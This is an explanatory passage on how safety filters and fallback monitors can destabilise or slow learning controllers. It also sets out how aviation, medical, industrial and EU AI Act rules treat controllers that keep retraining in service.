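A filter that acts all the time is a control loop. If the learner's commands always exceed what the tank's filter allows, the filter determines every command and works exactly like a proportional controller with a gain of 0.2, so it can become unstable in the same way. With an actuator 12 times as strong as modelled, the level goes from 9 to 11.4, then 8.0, then 12.7. If readings arrive one step late, the 20% rule still keeps the level below 10, but any rule above 25% lets it overshoot. A 50% rule takes the level from 9 to 9.5, then 10, then 10.25.

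Even an accurate filter can stop a stable controller from working properly. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list oscillations of constant size, growth without limit and unwanted resting points among the possible effects. For example, a robot might head straight for a goal behind a round pillar while the filter removes the part of each command that points into the pillar. When the robot is directly in front of the pillar, the whole command points into it, so the filter removes the whole command and the robot stays there. Chen and colleagues adjusted the controller and filter together, which removed stable resting points of this kind in their numerical experiments.

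Switching between controllers can cause cycles too. Suppose the learner raises the tank's level by 0.5 a step and the fallback lowers it by 0.5. If the monitor switches to the fallback when the level reaches 9 and back to the learner when it drops below 9, the controller changes at every step. Most designs therefore delay the switch back. If the monitor keeps the fallback on until the level has fallen to 6, it switches only every six steps, but the level swings by 3 instead of 0.5. Nesti and colleagues used the same method on the pendulum, where the network regained control only when the index had fallen from 1 to 0.1.

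That worked because the cause was a brief push. If the cause is a bad update, the learner will bring the plant back to the limit each time it regains control. After a few interventions in quick succession, the monitor should leave the fallback in control until engineers restore an earlier version of the learner.

### How often the limits act and what they cost

The standard measure is the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changes the command by more than a small tolerance. The size of the changes also matters. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that, in simulated driving, one barrier-style filter changed commands by 45% less on average than a comparison filter. Without a filter, the car avoided collisions in 41% of runs.

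How much speed a robot loses by switching to a fallback controller depends on the task. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor never intervened on one path, and the robot averaged 0.543 metres a second, almost the same as with the learned controller alone. On a square path the monitor did intervene, and using the fallback lowered the average speed. To keep switching stable, the design used a waiting time of 12.45 seconds, in which a robot moving at 0.543 metres a second would travel nearly 7 metres. The researchers then ran the system on a real Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot.

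Several fallbacks may reduce this drawback, because each can recover from states that the others can't. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes three runs with such a system. The fallbacks took over three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the vehicle stayed within a metre of its path.

Nesti and colleagues' rover drove about 20 metres along a real corridor without a safety stop. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another run, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, and the monitor limited its speed in the bends and briefly on the straight, but the rover still reached the end.

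These tests support the claim that the mechanism works on real machines, but they are much too short to show how often it fails. Three runs without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% per run. Nesti and colleagues also trained both networks in simulation beforehand, so their results don't cover a controller that changes in service.

Recording how often the monitor overrides the learning controller would also give early warning of problems. If this intervention rate rises from 1% to 5% of steps over a month, either the learner is getting worse or the plant has changed, and engineers can investigate before anything crosses a limit. A rate of zero is harder to interpret, because the learner may be working well or the monitor may be reading a dead sensor. Operators should therefore occasionally hand control to the fallback on purpose.

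## How laws and certification rules treat systems that keep learning

Regulators can forbid a controller from learning in service, approve a specified range of changes in advance, or allow learning if someone monitors the results. All three approaches are in use, and the same machine can be permitted under one and prohibited under another.

Requiring a regulator to approve every version of a learning controller would in effect ban nightly retraining. At 2 a.m. every night, for example, a cooling controller's software might fit a new model to the last 30 days of records, calculate a new gain, test it and install it if it passes, with no human review. If each version needed an approval that took 90 days, the version running in mid-August would have learned from records made between mid-April and mid-May.

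### Rules that assume a finished system

Aviation regulators come closest to banning systems that keep learning. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drew a similar line that year in a concept paper on machine learning, which covers models trained offline and frozen before approval but excludes learning in operation. The exclusion isn't a ban, but it has much the same effect on manufacturers, who have no accepted way to show that such a system is safe.

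The nightly controller is hard to classify under this distinction. An engineer could call it learned because each version stays fixed for a day, but each version also changes the approved design, and aircraft makers need approval for design changes. Read literally, the distinction also groups a controller that adjusts one bounded gain with a network that has a million changing weights, although the first is far easier to verify.

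The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic industrial standard for electronic safety systems, advises against software that reconfigures itself during operation at the top three of its four safety levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses how to use AI in and around safety functions but sets no requirements.

These standards apply to safety functions, which a plant can keep separate from its ordinary control. A chiller, for example, has a switch that stops the compressor when the refrigerant pressure gets too high. If the switch is separate hardware with a fixed limit, the nightly controller can keep changing its gain without altering the safety function. The Simplex architecture relies on the same separation.

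### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, in its first application. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the agency authorises those changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them later without applying again. The FDA first issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the August 2025 version.

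According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA's guidance also explains which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

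If the cooling controller were a medical device, its plan might list one change, a new gain between 0.3 and 0.9. The plan would specify the records and tests needed to support each new gain, and assess what would happen if the gain were wrong. This structure doesn't obviously require a person to approve each version, so the plan could allow nightly retraining, though it would not cover replacing the gain with a neural network.

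A system with an approved plan still needs monitoring. If 5% of the nightly candidates were bad and the plan's test caught 95% of those, about one bad version a year would still get through (365 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9).

At least one authorised device already learns continuously. The FDA cleared the iLet, an automated insulin pump from the US company Beta Bionics, in 2023. The user enters their body weight, and the pump adapts its dosing to their glucose readings. It can give a different dose for the same announced meal in the third week than in the first, so it passes the gain test for learning.

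The program in the iLet insulin pump stays the same while the numbers it stores for the patient change. In effect, the FDA cleared the rule for updating those numbers, so the maker needs no new clearance each time the rule adjusts a dose. Change control plans cover changes to the program itself. An insulin overdose can be fatal, so the iLet shows that a regulator can clear a learning controller for a dangerous application. But the pump learns only a few quantities for one patient, so it is much easier to assess than a large network that retrains itself.

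### Predetermined changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, the category with the most demanding requirements. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. Any later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and also requires the initial assessment to have covered the changes.

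In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) explains that a modification is substantial under this rule if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. He finds routine retraining hard to classify. In his example, a company retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The nightly controller is hard to classify for the same reason, since the method and the kind of data stay the same while the behaviour changes a little. The provider can avoid the question by describing the retraining in the initial assessment.

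Schnurr notes that how broadly to describe it is a strategic choice. A broader range allows more updates but requires more evidence. For example, if the provider of the nightly controller wanted a gain range of 0.3 to 1.5 instead of 0.3 to 0.9, it would have to show that readings never arrive late.

A provider can easily specify a range for the gain, but a range for each of a network's thousands of weights would mean little. The provider could instead specify performance, for example that the water stays within half a degree of its setpoint. The reliability of such a limit depends on how it is tested, and the rival water model described earlier would pass a test on old records.

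Article 43 uses the initial assessment as a fixed reference point, which can reveal a gradual decline that a comparison with recent versions misses.

The rules on who does the assessing are weaker. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The provider can therefore choose the range, judge whether it is safe, and later decide that an update falls within it.

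The exception also applies to each system separately. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system within its approved plan. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may work worse although nobody has changed them. A cooling plant could fail in the same way if the nightly controller passed its settings to a pump controller from another company.

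An owner who retrains a controller outside the documented range may also take on new duties. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as the provider of the modified system, which then needs a new conformity assessment.

### The duty to control feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets a duty specifically for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

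This resembles an endogenous shift, but every controller's outputs influence its later inputs. The word "biased" presumably limits the duty to outputs that are systematically wrong, which fits a recruitment system better than a pump. It is unclear whether a regulator would call the pump speeds in the earlier heat-exchanger example biased, since each speed was correct for the latest data.

A careful provider could still comply by measuring the feedback, for instance with the randomised pre-cooling test described earlier.

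The rest of Article 15 applies to all high-risk systems, but parts of it are awkward to apply to systems that keep learning. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. The nightly controller's accuracy could change every night, so the safest figure to declare would be the worst its documented range allows. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which would include an attacker slowly biasing a sensor. They may use backup or fail-safe plans to make the system robust, and a verified fallback controller would seem to qualify.

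Article 15 leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they think earlier research neglected.

### What changed in 2026

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15 or of Article 43's exception for learning. It did not postpone Article 43, but that article has little practical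 effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

The Omnibus also affects whether the Act covers the nightly controller. In critical infrastructure and many regulated products, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or, for products, the product itself). The amended Act excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that saves electricity in an office would normally be exempt, however often it retrains.

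The law is less clear for data centres, because they may count as critical digital infrastructure. The definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property", which might cover overheated servers. But the provision that overrides the exclusion for performance optimisation mentions only health and safety. A provider could therefore argue that a controller is exempt if its failure would ruin servers but injure nobody.

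The Commission's guidelines do not settle this yet. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats the Act's definition of a safety component as independent of the definitions in other EU product laws. But the draft predates the new wording of the Act's definition.

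The European Union also moved machinery, which includes chillers, out of the AI Act's main regime and told the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Article 15 and the Act's rules on quality management, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 43. Future EU aviation rules must also take Article 15 into account, and the Omnibus does not mention Article 43 there either. Article 15's duty to control feedback loops will therefore carry over to chillers and aircraft, but Article 43's exception for predetermined learning will not do so automatically.

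The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has its own definition of substantial modification. It also requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves by itself through machine learning. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, points out that no harmonised AI standards exist yet under the regulation, although its essential safety requirements still apply.

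Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining a system every night by the same method is arguably not a design change. A controller installed in 2027 could therefore keep learning for years without having to meet the requirements, while a company that redesigned the learning method to make it safer might have to meet them immediately.

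### Permission with monitoring

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical plants. The guidance recommends, but does not require, that operators understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance for it, and keep human oversight and failsafe mechanisms in place. It does not ban learning in service or create an approval process, so the nightly controller could run as long as its operators supervise it properly.

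The AI Act requires monitoring after sale as well as advance approval. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says that providers of high-risk systems need this monitoring partly to help them deal with risks from systems that keep learning. Where relevant, providers should also analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems, which might catch the problem with the hospital alarms. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

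Monitoring detects a bad version of the controller only after that version has started running the plant, so relying on monitoring alone is more suitable for an office than for a reactor. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the nightly controller, including rules for products it could only hypothetically be part of.

| Rules | May it retrain every night? | Who checks a new version? |
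|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, office cooling | Yes, normally exempt | No check required |
| EU AI Act, data centre, if high-risk | Yes, within the documented range | The provider, which assesses the range once |
| EU Machinery Regulation, safety component | Unsettled until the Commission adds the AI requirements | An outside body assesses the original product |
| FDA, if it were a medical device | Yes, if the plan describes it | The manufacturer, by a method the FDA approved |
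| FAA and EASA, if it were on an aircraft | No established route in the 2024 documents | The regulator, or a process it has approved |
| IEC 61508, if it performed a safety function | Advised against at the upper three levels | Depends on the safety level |
| CISA and partners | Yes, with oversight | The operator |

The severity of an accident only partly explains these differences, since an insulin pump can kill too. The pump doses one patient, who can disconnect it and inject insulin by hand. An aircraft carries many people and can't stop in mid-air while engineers investigate a bad update. Aviation regulators also have less reason to hurry, because their existing methods already work well for frozen controllers.

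### Whether re-approval delays safety fixes

Manufacturers object that having to seek approval again keeps known faults in service while a fix is reviewed. Suppose 1,000 controllers share a fault that makes each of them shut down its plant once every 1,000 days, or about one shutdown a day across them all. During a 90-day review of the fix, the fault would cause about 90 shutdowns. Suppose also that one unreviewed fix in 20 makes matters worse, causing ten extra shutdowns a day for a month before the manufacturer withdraws it. Skipping the review would then cause 15 shutdowns on average, far fewer than 90, so in this example the review does more harm than it prevents.

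The AI Act's wording gives the objection some support. Schnurr describes its definition of substantial modification as neutral about whether a change is for better or worse, and an unforeseen change that improves compliance arguably "affects" it too. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, uses a narrower definition, which requires that the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.

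Under the Blue Guide, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. Schnurr suggests lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, similar to those that already exist for medical software in the EU. Foreseeable fixes can also be approved in advance in a change control plan.

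Plans help least with unforeseen faults, which may be the most urgent. A fallback controller is more useful for these. If the 1,000 plants can switch to a fixed gain on the day someone discovers the fault, they will use some extra electricity during the 90-day review but avoid 90 shutdowns. The manufacturer could include this switch in its first assessment, along with the right to stop the learning, restore an earlier version or tighten a limit at any time. Even these changes need testing in advance, because a tighter limit on the gain could leave the controller too weak after a pump failure.

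The objection remains strong for a plant that can't run without its learning controller. But such a plant would have nothing to switch to if a new version failed, so a regulator would have good reason not to approve the plant.
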